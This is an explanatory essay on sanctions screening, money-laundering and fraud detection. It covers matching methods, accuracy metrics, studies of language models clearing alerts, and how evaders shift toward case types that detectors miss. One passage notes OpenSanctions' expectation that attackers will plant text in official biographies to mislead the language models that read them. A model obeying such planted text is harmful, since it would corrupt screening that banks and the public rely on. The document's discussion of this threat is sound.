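# Concentration of AI Errors in Sanctions Screening and Fraud Detection

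## How banks screen names and payments, and how accuracy is scored

Sanctions screening compares a bank's customers and payments with official lists of people and organisations that the law bans it from dealing with. Banks also run transaction monitoring, which checks payments, usually after they are made, for patterns that suggest money laundering, and fraud detection, which tries to stop thieves from spending or moving other people's money. Software does most of this work. A detector is any rule, matching algorithm or AI model that decides whether a case gets flagged, and no detector catches everything.

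The illicit cases that a detector misses can bunch together for two reasons. The detector may handle a recognisable group of cases badly, such as names transliterated from Arabic, or evaders (people who try to get illicit cases past a detector) may learn which groups pass and shift their cases into those groups. How much either kind of bunching matters depends on how the systems work and on how banks and researchers score them.

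### Who issues the lists

The UN Security Council keeps a single list for all its sanctions regimes, and member states must apply it. The *United Nations Security Council Consolidated List* held 684 individuals and 193 organisations after its March 2025 update. The European Union publishes its own list. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the much longer Specially Designated Nationals List. Britain ran two overlapping lists until 28 January 2026, when the Foreign Office's UK Sanctions List became the only one, according to the UK government's *Moving to a single list for UK sanctions designations*.

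A bank that works across borders usually screens against several lists, which change constantly. The U.S. Treasury's May 2026 press release, *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries*, reports that annual additions in the United States rose from 880 in 2017 to more than 3,000 in 2024. They fell to 1,764 in 2025, according to *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026), a yearly tally by the Washington think tank CNAS.

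An entry on the UN list can hold a name in Latin letters and in the original script, aliases, dates and places of birth, nationality and passport numbers. The UN grades each alias as good or low quality, depending on whether it is enough to identify the person. Many fields are empty. In July 2026, the Treasury conceded in *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative* that some American entries more than twenty years old lack enough information for effective screening. Sanctions also apply to some parties that don't appear on any list. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, they cover any company at least half owned by sanctioned persons.

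### One customer, from list entry to decision

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, distinguishes customer screening from transaction screening in its *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019). Banks screen customers when they open an account and again at intervals, as often as daily. Transaction screening checks the parties to a payment. Banks commonly screen cross-border payments in real time, because a sanctions breach is complete once the money has moved.

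Suppose a sanctions list names Dmitri Volkarev, an invented person, and he applies for an account with a passport that spells his name Dmitry Volkaryov. Both spellings are plausible renderings of the same Cyrillic name.

The bank's software begins with candidate retrieval, also called blocking, which picks out the list entries worth comparing with him. A bank may have hundreds of thousands of customers and each list thousands of people, many with several aliases, so comparing every pair carefully would take too long. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes how this step works at OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges 293 sources of sanctions and related data into one database. An index holds short runs of letters from each name and identifiers such as passport and tax numbers. Two records that share nothing in the index are never compared, so later steps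 cannot catch a match between them.

Next, the software gives each surviving pair a similarity score. The commonest method is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into the other. To get from "Dmitri Volkarev" to "Dmitry Volkaryov" takes three edits. The last letter of the first name changes from i to y, the e in the surname becomes a y, and an o goes in after it. A simple way to turn this into a score out of 100 is to divide the edits by the length of the longer name, here 16 characters including the space, and take the result away from one:

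1 − 3/16 = 0.81, or a score of 81.

Suppose that an unrelated customer, Dmitri Volkanov, applies on the same day. His 15-character name is two edits away from the listed one and scores 87, which is higher than the listed man's own score.

Banks therefore use more elaborate forms of this "fuzzy" matching, which accepts near as well as exact matches. Some algorithms ignore word order, some give more weight to the first letters, and some compare how names sound. OFAC's public search tool combines a phonetic algorithm with two others, according to OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021). Many banks also consider details other than the name. *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* (Kim and Yang, 2024) describes a common Dutch practice of giving the name 70% of the weight and the date and place of birth 15% each.

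The software then compares the score with a threshold and, if the score is high enough, raises an alert, which flags the case for review. At a threshold of 85, Volkanov raises an alert and Volkaryov passes. At 80 both raise alerts, and at 90 neither does. Regulators leave the choice of threshold to the bank. OFAC (2014) declines to recommend one because each search has its own facts.

An alert goes to a first-level analyst, who checks whether the customer is the person on the list. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) sets out a policy for this step and tests whether language models can apply it. The policy allows the analyst to dismiss an alert only on clear evidence that the customer is someone else, such as a birth date that fits none of the listed dates. A swapped day and month, a different transliteration, or a different nationality is not enough. Alerts the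 analyst cannot dismiss go to a second-level investigator, who can look further. Some banks require two people to approve a decision, which the industry calls four-eye review.

Even a good matching algorithm can make mistakes when it relies on names alone. Smith and colleagues found two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons with exactly the same name and country. A production algorithm scored the pair 0.98 out of 1, although the men had different fathers and national identity numbers.

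If the match is confirmed, the bank must freeze the assets or refuse the transaction, depending on the sanctions programme, unless an exemption or licence permits the transaction. In guidance updated in September 2026, OFAC gives American firms ten business days to report either step. It also lets a bank proceed if it has reviewed the available information and can reasonably conclude that the match is false.

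### Looking for behaviour instead of names

In transaction monitoring, the detector flags conduct that resembles money laundering, because there is no list of undiscovered launderers to check against. An analyst then judges whether the conduct has an innocent explanation.

*Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (2018) gives the example of an American bank that pays an outside firm to flag every transaction above $10,000. The firm also flags amounts just under $10,000 and runs of smaller payments within a day, which may be signs of structuring, the splitting of cash transactions to stay below a reporting threshold. A second analyst reviews each flag, and a third, at headquarters, decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the authorities and suspend the account. Such rules flag many ordinary transactions. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu,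 2026) describes the work as dominated by high alert volumes and a heavy burden of false positives.

Banks now use machine-learning models, either alongside these rules or on top of them. The models score accounts on many signals and can detect patterns that no one has written a rule for. One use is finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass on stolen funds.

Card-fraud scoring also looks at behaviour, but much faster. While the shopper waits, a model compares the purchase with the card's history (amount, merchant, place, device) and the bank approves it, declines it or asks for further proof of identity. Cardholders often notice a theft and complain within weeks, so the bank soon learns of many of the frauds it let through. Usually nobody complains about a laundered payment, or about a payment to a sanctioned party that both sides wanted.

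### What the scores measure

A detector can flag an illicit case (a catch) or pass it (a miss, or false negative). It can also flag a legitimate case (a false alarm, or false positive) or correctly pass it. The usual measures are ratios of the counts of these four outcomes.

- Accuracy is the share of all cases, illicit and legitimate, that the detector gets right.
- Recall is the share of illicit cases that it catches. The miss rate is one minus recall.
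- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly illicit.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as twice the catches divided by the sum of twice the catches, the misses and the false alarms. It is high only when precision and recall are both high.

The trouble with accuracy is that illicit cases are rare. Take an invented bank that handles a million payments, of which 1,000 are illicit. A detector that flags nothing at all is right about the other 999,000 payments and so is 99.9% accurate. Its recall is zero. Compare it with a working detector at two threshold settings:

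| Setting | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 99.9% | 0% | undefined | 0 |
| Low threshold | 800 | 200 | 9,200 | 99.1% | 80% | 8% | 0.15 |
| High threshold | 500 | 500 | 500 | 99.9% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

The low threshold stops four in five illicit payments but has the lowest accuracy of the three settings, while the high threshold is only as accurate as doing nothing. Both thresholds have a higher F1 score than doing nothing, but the high threshold scores best even though it lets through 300 more illicit payments than the low one. F1 gives misses and false alarms equal weight, and a bank or government may weigh them differently.

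Every measure except recall also depends on how common illicit cases are in the data. In the set of record pairs that Smith and colleagues released, 76.9% are true matches, because candidate retrieval has already removed the obvious mismatches. A method that always answers "match" therefore reaches an F1 of 0.870 on this set. Kim and Yang put false positives at over 90% of the sanctions alerts that reach a bank's analysts, which means a precision below 10%. A score on the released pairs therefore cannot be assumed to hold for a bank's alerts.

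Precision is the easiest of these measures for a bank to observe, because its analysts review the alerts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a money-mule detector in live use and reports its "yield rate", which is in effect its precision. On production alerts, the older rules had a yield of 61% and the new system 89%. The higher yield saves analysts a lot of time, but it doesn't measure how many mules either system missed, because the missed accounts raised no alert and nobody reviewed them.

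### What each error costs, and to whom

A bank that misses a sanctions match can be penalised. Sanctions liability is strict, so the bank can be in breach even if it did not know whom it was dealing with. The wider harm occurs outside the bank, when money reaches an armed group or a weapons programme. In card fraud, the cardholder, the merchant or the bank bears the loss, depending on the rules that apply.

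Banks pay analysts to review false alarms, which also delay honest customers. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a study by two Federal Reserve economists, lists slower payments and a worse customer experience among the harms. In name screening, false alarms most affect people whose names resemble a listed one, and someone with a common name may face the same questions repeatedly. To spare them, banks keep "good guys" lists of customers they have already cleared.

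False alarms can also cause misses, because an analyst who dismisses false alerts all day has less attention for the rare true one. According to the Treasury's May 2026 release, businesses have complained that reviewing low-risk matches takes resources away from detecting sophisticated evasion schemes.

The threshold sets the balance between false alerts and missed matches. Allen and Hatfield tested fuzzy matching on organisation names and street addresses derived from OFAC's lists, at thresholds of 80, 85, 90 and 95. As the threshold rose, precision improved and recall fell steeply, because the scores of true and false matches overlap and a threshold that excludes more false matches also excludes more true ones. If every true match scored higher than every false one, a bank could set the threshold between the two groups and make no errors, but the two Volkarevs and Volkanov show why there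 is often no gap. A better detector separates the two groups of scores more, and the language models in the same study did this well enough that moving the threshold made little difference.

### The average and the people behind it

Each of these scores is an average over a test set, so it depends on which cases the set contains. Researchers can also compute a separate miss rate for each case type, a recognisable group of cases such as names in a particular transliteration. Huyut did this with 1,200 synthetic customers modelled on people on the British and EU lists, 200 for each of six kinds of name. Fuzzy matching at a threshold of 85 raised an alert on the right person for 93.1% of them. It found every customer who used the exact listed name, 90.5% of those whose Cyrillic names appeared in Turkish romanisation, and 69.0% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names.

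The 93.1% average is for a test set that Huyut built with equal numbers of the six kinds. With more Turkish spellings in the set, the same software would have had a lower average. In ordinary testing, a researcher can deal with this by sampling the cases that a bank really sees. This is harder with sanctions evaders, launderers and fraudsters, who partly control the form in which their cases arrive and can change it when a bank tightens its checks. Smith and colleagues put robustness against deliberate evasion outside the scope of their benchmark, on which the best model reached an F1 of 99.0%. It is unclear what a bank can conclude from an average score when the people it most wants to catch choose their cases in order to pass.

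## The view that average accuracy on realistic tests is a fair guide

One view is that a bank can learn a lot about a detector from its average accuracy on a realistic test. A test that uses real lists and the kinds of mistakes found in real records resembles the detector's daily work, so a detector that scores higher should let fewer sanctioned people and launderers through. Few people defend this view explicitly, but researchers rely on it whenever they sum up a detector in one F1 score or one percentage improvement.

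### The case from ordinary noise

On this view, most misses are accidents. A clerk drops a middle name, a passport office spells a Russian surname differently from the list, or a company writes "Ltd" where the list has "Limited". In these cases nobody is trying to fool the software, and better software fixes the problem.

A British enforcement case fits this description well. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the part of the British Treasury that enforces financial sanctions, fined Bank of Scotland £160,000 and explained why in *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026). In February 2023, a sanctioned British citizen used a UK passport to open an account at Halifax, one of the bank's brands. The name on the passport differed from the official list: the first name had one letter changed and one added, the middle name was missing, and the surname had one letter changed.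 OFSI said the changed letters are common equivalents in Russian-to-English translation. The sanctions software raised no alert.

A separate check for politically exposed persons (holders of public office and people close to them) did raise an alert the next day, because the bank's commercial list for that check included the passport's spelling. A reviewer took up the alert on 20 February and found that the customer was under sanctions, but wrongly concluded that Britain, like the EU, had since removed the name. The bank did not restrict the account until 24 February, and £75,000 of the £76,000 paid into it arrived between those two dates. OFSI considers that a better matching algorithm or a fuller list might have caught the name at the start.

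One case can't show what most misses are like, and banks can report only the misses they later notice. OFSI also doesn't explain why the customer used that passport, and the bank's records would look the same if the customer had chosen it for its spelling.

The official data contains plenty of noise too. Smith and colleagues found that the median record in the OpenSanctions database has only five fields filled in, and that 13.8% of records include an alias. In their data, 12,453 true matches pair records whose listed countries don't overlap. A detector therefore has to handle incomplete and conflicting records even when no one is trying to evade it.

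Defenders of average scores can also reply that the test data already include people who tried to hide. Sanctions lists contain aliases, some of which listed people used to avoid notice, so a test built from the lists covers some past concealment. Smith and colleagues connect recall to evasion when they write, "Each point of recall closes a route by which designated parties evade screening". But the lists can contain only the aliases that the authorities discovered, so a test built from them omits false names that went undetected.

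The remaining argument is that a more accurate detector saves analysts time. In the invented bank of the previous section, the low threshold caught 800 illicit payments but gave analysts 10,000 alerts to review. A detector that removed 92% of the false alarms and still caught all 800 payments would leave 1,536 alerts. The bank could then give each alert more attention, or lower the threshold again and catch more. This argument applies to deliberate evasion as well as accidental misses, since a careful analyst may notice what the software missed.

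### Company names and addresses

The 92% in that example is a real result from Allen and Hatfield, economists at the Federal Reserve. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and compared each with an identical copy, a version with harmless differences, a similar string that refers to something else, and an unrelated string. This gave 2,756 comparisons. For "Havin Bank Limited", the harmless variant was "Havin Bank Ltd" and the misleading one was "Haven Banking Co."

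GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the close variants in small batches, and the economists reviewed them. Eight other models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four developers, then scored how likely each pair was to be a match. Across thresholds from 80 to 95, the four larger models produced an average of 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and detected 11% more true matches. The smaller models produced 80% fewer false positives and had the same gain in detection.

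The gain in detection depended heavily on which method the language models were compared with. They detected 40% more matches than the average fuzzy method working on raw text. Allen and Hatfield then removed punctuation and capital letters and expanded common abbreviations, using 17 replacements for names and 37 for addresses, and the gap fell to about 17%. It fell to 11% against a fuzzy method that chooses among several algorithms according to the lengths of the strings. More than half of the original advantage therefore came from noise that simple cleaning could remove, which is good evidence for the argument from ordinary noise, at least for this kind of data. The reduction in false positives stayed at around 90% throughout.

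The overall scores in this study need some care, because half of the comparisons are easy. An identical copy gets a fuzzy score of 100, and few methods would confuse two unrelated strings. Suppose a detector has an overall recall of 95% and catches every identical copy. The test contains 1,378 true matches, half of them copies, and the detector catches 95% of the total, or 1,309. Subtracting the 689 copies leaves 620 of the 689 close variants:

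620 / 689 = 0.90, or a recall of 90%.

The miss rate on the close variants is thus 10%, double the overall rate of 5%.

The same dilution makes the language models' lead over the fuzzy method look smaller than it is on hard cases. If their overall recall were 95%, and 11% higher than the fuzzy method's, the fuzzy method would have an overall recall of 0.95 / 1.11, or about 86%. On the close variants, its recall would be about 71%, against 90% for the language models.

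The test's omissions matter more. Allen and Hatfield excluded personal names because OFAC's lists contain many phonetic transliterations of them, and comparing sounds was beyond the study's scope. They used addresses and organisations from ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States) because they felt able to check those results. All ten countries use the Roman alphabet. The most common origin languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, and Allen and Hatfield warn that their clean-up rules would be less reliable for names transliterated from these languages.

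Neither Volkarev nor the Bank of Scotland customer could have appeared in this test. The result is strong evidence about Western company names and addresses but weak evidence about case types such as Huyut's Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names.

Speed is another difference between the test and a bank's daily work. The larger models took about three minutes to make 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy algorithms took about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade that accepts exact copies and pairs with a fuzzy score above 98, rejects pairs below 45, and sends only the rest to a language model. This cut the running time by 45% with almost no change in accuracy. However, they chose the two limits from scores on their own test data. At a bank with other kinds of names, more true matches could score below 45 and be rejected before reaching the language model.

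The economists compared pairs of strings rather than testing a whole screening system. They acknowledged this and suggested that later studies screen against complete lists.

### Records from 293 sources

Smith and colleagues used test data much closer in variety to real sanctions data. Their 755,540 labelled pairs come from OpenSanctions' merging of duplicate records and include people, companies and ships, in seven scripts. They compared OpenSanctions' production rules with nine language models on samples of up to 10,000 pairs. The rules reached an F1 of 91.3%, and GPT-4o, the best of the models, reached 99.0%.

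The counts behind these scores give a different picture of the improvement. This table converts the results for three of the detectors into counts per 1,000 pairs:

| Detector | True matches found | Missed matches | False matches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production rules | 766 | 4 | 141 | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 762 | 7 | 9 | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 708 | 61 | 6 | 95.5% |

The rules miss almost no true matches, because OpenSanctions sets a very low threshold and leaves its analysts to reject the false ones. They wrongly accept about three in five of the pairs that are not matches. GPT-4o's higher F1 comes entirely from rejecting more of these pairs, and it misses slightly more true matches than the rules do.

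Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, also beats the rules on F1 while missing more than ten times as many matches. A bank mainly worried about letting sanctioned people through would have no reason to replace the rules with it, but one short of analysts might well prefer GPT-4o and could argue that the time saved is worth three more misses in every thousand pairs.

Smith and colleagues also examined what the errors had in common. The rules match too readily, as with the two Pakistani namesakes. The language models' errors are of two kinds. In some, the model misses a true match between records in different scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic, because it doesn't recognise the transliteration. In others, it treats a small slip, such as a date or identity number that is off by one, as proof that the records describe different people. The prompt may have encouraged the second kind, because it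 included an instruction to look for contradictions.

Both kinds of error are ordinary noise, which again supports the view that most misses are accidents. They also show that average accuracy is a poor measure of performance on a rare case type. Only 3.83% of the pairs combine a Latin-script record with one in another script. A detector that got one in ten of these wrong and everything else right would still be 99.6% accurate. A bank with many customers from Russia or the Gulf would see such pairs far more often.

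The headline scores include some very easy pairs. When OpenSanctions merges two records of the same politician, its software automatically merges the attached records of the offices that the politician has held. These propagated pairs make up 33.6% of the data and are all matches by construction, which partly explains why a detector that labels every pair a match reaches an F1 of 0.87. Among the pairs that analysts judged themselves, about 65% are matches, and the same detector would score about 0.79.

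Smith and colleagues argue that the propagated pairs raise every detector's F1 without changing the detectors' ranking. But the pairs can also lower the miss rate. GPT-4o misses 0.9% of all true matches, but if it gets every propagated pair right, it misses about 1.6% of the matches that needed an analyst, which is still very low.

The 99% has two other limits as a guide for banks. First, the test contains only pairs that survived candidate retrieval, so a match lost at that step doesn't count as a miss for any detector. Second, both records in a pair come from published sources such as sanctions lists, company registers and Wikidata, whereas a bank compares a list entry with details supplied by the customer. Smith and colleagues recognise the first limit, and conclude that matching pairs is approaching a practical ceiling and that researchers should turn to the other steps, including retrieval.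 They claim better matching on varied and incomplete records, but they don't claim that the detectors are safe against evaders.

### Whether cheaper review catches more

The argument about analysts' time depends on the savings going into finding more cases. OpenSanctions describes an experimental system of its own in *How LLMs are changing screening*. One language model proposes a decision on whether two records describe the same person, and another, in the role of a senior reviewer, looks for reasons to distrust the proposal. If the two models disagree, the pair goes to a human.

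In one case, a name-matching score of 0.97 favoured merging two Austrian records of deputy councillors, one for Schlins and one for Schruns, but the language model identified these as different villages and kept the records apart. Analysts used to have to judge every uncertain pair by hand, and most of the less obvious duplicates went unexamined. According to OpenSanctions, the new system examines many more of them, and the database now has fewer people split across several incomplete records. Screening improves when one record holds everything known about a person, so here the saved effort went into better detection. However, OpenSanctions gives no figures for the improvement and is describing its own product.

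It also reports that some models wrongly doubted that a defence minister could later become prime minister, because the jobs are so different. OpenSanctions expects someone to eventually plant text in an official online biography to mislead the models that read it, which would be an attack rather than noise in the data.

Investigating a money-laundering alert is harder than matching two records, and AI models do much worse at it. Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, reports on a benchmark in which Bretton AI, a company that sells AI services to banks, gave 14 current models 79 alert investigations. To pass an investigation, a model had to decide correctly whether to escalate the case and produce an accurate record that could justify the decision. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43%.

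Overall, the models agreed with human analysts 65% of the time. On complex cases with ten or more counterparties, the average pass rate was 13%, and every model failed the same 24 of the 79 cases. Eight of the models missed suspicious cases more often than they escalated innocent ones. If a bank used one of those eight to clear alerts without human checks, some of the time it saved would come from dismissing suspicious cases that its detector had already caught.

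The benchmark is small and comes from a vendor, and its strict pass mark makes the models' judgment look worse than the 65% agreement does. Even so, a bank can't assume that a 99% score for matching records will hold for the next step of the process. Anyone who relies on average accuracy needs a separate average for each task the software will perform.

### Laundering patterns across banks

Researchers have no list of launderers to test against, so they have run the most ambitious tests of transaction monitoring on invented payments. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, has run two such tests through its Innovation Hub. Both started from the observation that launderers move money through accounts at several banks, and each bank sees only part of the chain.

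The earlier test, BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023), simulated domestic and international payments, including some made by money-laundering networks. Some networks passed money through layers of accounts, and others used structuring. The project compared detectors given payment data from one bank, one country, or several countries.

Fixed rules applied within single banks found at most 25% of the launderers. Machine-learning models using the same single-bank data found more than twice as many. The best model, a graph neural network, which learns from the pattern of who pays whom, found about 80% when given data on payments across borders. When the data were encrypted or blurred to protect privacy, the best arrangement still found about 75%, three times as many as the rules, with up to 80% fewer false positives.

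These averages come from a simplified setting in which every payment record was complete and in the same format, and no laundering event lasted longer than 14 days. The team also assumed that illicit patterns would remain stable, so that a model trained on past cases could recognise future ones. That assumption is reasonable for comparing a single bank's view with a wider one, which was the project's purpose, but it rules out launderers changing their methods once banks adopted the new detector. The next phase, announced on the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* page in July 2025, aims at real-world trials.

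*Project Hertha*, a joint project of the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, partly tested detectors on new laundering methods. The team simulated a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. They trained detectors on seven of the types, using the first nine months of data. They then tested them on the last three months, on those seven types and the three left out of training. Each detector flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest. The table gives the share of illicit accounts found.

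| Types of scheme | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (seven types) | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New (three types) | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All ten | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The combined approach found 12% more illicit accounts than banks alone, and 26% more for the new types. Illicit accounts made up about 1% of the total, so finding 49% of them means that roughly half of the flagged accounts were innocent. That would be very good in an industry where false alarms can reach 95% of alerts.

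The middle row is the most encouraging result in these studies for anyone who trusts average scores. The detectors found a third of the accounts involved in types of scheme they had never seen, or two-fifths with the payment system's help. On the payment system's data, trained models found 31% of the accounts in new schemes, while models that only look for unusual behaviour found 5%, so past cases evidently have something in common with new ones.

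But the detectors did considerably worse on the new types than on the known ones, so the 44% and 49% in the bottom row depend on how many schemes of each kind the team put into the test. Individual types differed even more. Average precision, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds, ranged from almost zero for some types to around 90% for the easiest. Errors were concentrated in the sense that most misses fell in a few case types.

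The Hertha team recommends its method as a supplement to banks' own monitoring, and says it is more useful for schemes that involve many accounts than for those that use few accounts and mix cash with other payments. The simulation's designers fixed the proportion of each type of scheme, and the team chose which three types would be new. Simulated launderers could not learn which types the detectors were missing and switch to them.

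## The view that evaders choose which errors occur

Real launderers, fraudsters and sanctioned people can change their methods in response to a detector, unlike the simulated launderers in Project Hertha, and they gain by finding the cases that pass. On this view, evaders have selected many of a bank's misses. A detector with a recall of 93% on a realistic test may therefore stop far fewer than 93% of the people trying to get past it.

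### The selection formula

Suppose that a tester sorts the illicit cases in a test set into types. Let w_i be the share of those cases that belong to type i, and m_i the miss rate for that type. The average miss rate is each type's miss rate multiplied by its share, added up over all the types:

average miss rate in the test = Σ w_i m_i

Once the detector is in use, evaders decide how many cases of each type arrive. Call the shares they choose v_i. If the detector still misses the same proportion of each type, then

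miss rate in use = Σ v_i m_i

and the test understates the misses by the difference:

gap = Σ (v_i − w_i) m_i

Huyut's fuzzy-matching test supplies real miss rates to put into the formula. The table gives the results for all six kinds of name.

| Kind of name | Customers | Recall | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact listed name | 200 | 100% | 0 |
| Listed alias | 200 | 100% | 0 |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 200 | 69% | 62 |
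| Turkish romanisation of a Cyrillic name | 200 | 90.5% | 19 |
| Changed word order or dropped part | 200 | 100% | 0 |
| Typing errors | 200 | 99% | 2 |
| All | 1,200 | 93.1% | 83 |

Each kind of name makes up a sixth of the test, so the average miss rate is

(0 + 0 + 31 + 9.5 + 0 + 1) / 6 = 6.9%.

If every evader used a Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name, v_i would be 1 for that type and 0 for the others, and the miss rate would be 31%. If half of them did so and the rest were spread across the six types as in the test, the miss rate would be 19%.

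The argument holds only if the detector misses some types more often than others, and evaders can find those types and switch to them without too much expense or effort. If the software missed 6.9% of every kind of name, evaders would gain nothing by switching, however easily they could do it. If they could not tell which kind it missed most often, or could not change how their names appeared, they could not exploit the difference.

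The same reasoning applies to any predictive model. According to *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), the effect of a change in the mix of groups depends on how much the shares change, how much the groups' error rates differ, and whether the groups with more errors grow. The direction matters because evaders can guess wrong. If they all relied on typing errors, the miss rate in Huyut's example would fall to 1%. The worst possible mix consists entirely of the group with the highest error, as *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) points out for models used on different groups of patients.

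Evaders' choices can also change which of two detectors is better. A detector that missed 10% of every kind of name would do worse than Huyut's software on the test, but it would stop more evaders if more than about 13% of them switched to the Turkish spellings.

An upgrade can likewise help less against evaders than it does on average. Huyut added a second search that uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to names so that similar names get similar numbers, even across scripts. Missed customers fell 27%, from 83 to 61, but misses among Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names fell only 16%, from 62 to 52.

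### Huyut's experiment

The name search was only the first step of the experiment, which was mainly meant to test whether language models could do the work of a first-level analyst.

Huyut took 7,103 entries for people on the British and EU sanctions lists, covering 5,296 individuals, and built 12,200 synthetic customers. Of these customers, 1,200 were listed people. Half of the 1,200 had birth dates that agreed with the list, and half had small discrepancies that analysts should ignore under the policy, such as a swapped day and month. The other 11,000 customers were innocent: some shared a name with a listed person but were born at least five years apart, some had the same birth date and a similar-looking family name, and the rest were a general population.

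The fuzzy search raised 5,823 alerts. Three open-weight models, which a bank can download and run itself, then judged each alert using the policy, the customer's record and the full list entry. Huyut compared the models with simple rules. The most useful rule dismissed an alert only if the birth dates conflicted under the policy. A stricter rule that accepted only exact birth-date matches missed 49% of the listed people.

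| Method | Listed people missed, all customers | Listed people missed, faulty customers removed | Innocent customers passed on to investigators, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 1.8% | 0% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.6 |

Each miss rate is a percentage of the listed people for whom the search had raised an alert. All three models saved investigators work, and Gemma sent them 98% fewer innocent customers than the date rule did.

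Huyut preregistered a safety test, which a model would pass if its miss rate was no more than two percentage points above the rule's, after allowing for sampling error. All three models passed. But the rule should not have missed anyone, because no listed customer was supposed to have a conflicting birth date, so Huyut traced the rule's misses.

The rule's misses came from a fault in the program that generated the customers. To create a small discrepancy, the program sometimes changed one digit of the day of birth. When this gave day 0 or a day after the 28th, it used the 18th instead, which was a real conflict for people born at the end of a month. The fault affected 21 customers, fewer than 2% of the listed customers, all in the group with small date discrepancies. The rule correctly dismissed their alerts, while the models passed them on against the policy, which made the models look as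 safe as the rule. Removing these customers reversed the main safety result, because the rule then missed nobody and none of the models met the margin.

Each model also had its own weakness. Nearly all of DeepSeek's misses involved small date discrepancies, which it usually treated as conflicts. Gemma mostly went wrong on names, treating typing errors or a changed word order as signs of a different person. Qwen usually assessed the name and date correctly but dismissed the alert anyway, so a reviewer who read only its reasons would usually have found nothing wrong.

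The weak case types therefore depend on which model a bank uses. DeepSeek missed 20 of the 559 listed people with small date discrepancies but only 1 of the 558 whose dates agreed. If all evaders had slightly wrong birth dates, its miss rate would rise from 1.9% to 3.6%. This effect is much smaller than the one in the name search, which lost 83 listed people before they reached any model, compared with 24 lost by the worst model.

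None of these customers was trying to evade screening. Huyut's program wrote the names as they might appear in a Turkish bank, where Turkish spellings of Arabic names are normal, so the misses are ordinary noise in the sense of the previous section. The experiment is good evidence that misses are uneven, but it provides no evidence that evaders know this or act on it.

The 31% figure is also too high for evaders who cannot choose freely. A person with a Russian name cannot easily adopt an Arabic one, and any new spelling may need a matching passport. If evaders were split equally among those with Arabic-origin names, Cyrillic names and neither, and each used the type open to them that screening misses most often, the miss rate would be (31 + 9.5 + 1) / 3, or about 14%, which is twice the average but less than half of the worst case.

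The 31% figure understates how often an evader who knows the software well would succeed. The search is deterministic, so the same name always gets the same result. Of the 200 Turkish spellings, 62 always pass and 138 never do. An evader who knew which spellings passed, and could use one of them, would succeed every time. The damage from selection therefore depends on what evaders know and what they can change. Researchers have studied both by treating detection as a game.

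### Detection as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) presents an early version of the game in which one player explicitly tries to avoid detection. It names fraud detection as one setting and tests the game on email spam. A player called Classifier learns from labelled examples, gains from right answers and loses from wrong ones. Its opponent, Adversary, can alter malicious cases but not innocent ones. Adversary loses something with each alteration and gains when a malicious case passes. Its best strategy is to find the change that gets the case through with the smallest loss, and to make it only if that loss is less than the gain.

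The experiment used 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Adversary gained 20 units for each spam message that got through and lost one unit for each word it added. An ordinary spam filter missed 94 (20%) of the original spam messages. After Adversary added words, the filter missed all 481. In terms of the selection formula, Adversary had moved every message into a type with a miss rate of 100%.

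Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter designed to account for these changes. It missed 93 messages and raised no false alarms, a complete recovery. It did less well when the adversary replaced words with synonyms instead of adding new ones, missing 164 messages compared with the ordinary filter's 408.

These results assume that each player knows the other's costs and that Adversary knows exactly how the ordinary filter works. Dalvi and colleagues accepted that this is unlikely in practice. When they ran the game for several rounds in one of the spam settings, words that helped spam get through in one round became signs of spam in the next, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels without settling.

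A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. They studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it, and found efficient ways to do this for linear classifiers, which add up a weighted score for each feature. Keeping a detector secret may therefore only delay an evader who can test it and see the results.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) extended the idea to people who are not criminals. Its example is a school that admits children partly according to the number of books at home, because this number predicts success. Parents who know the rule can buy many books that nobody will read.

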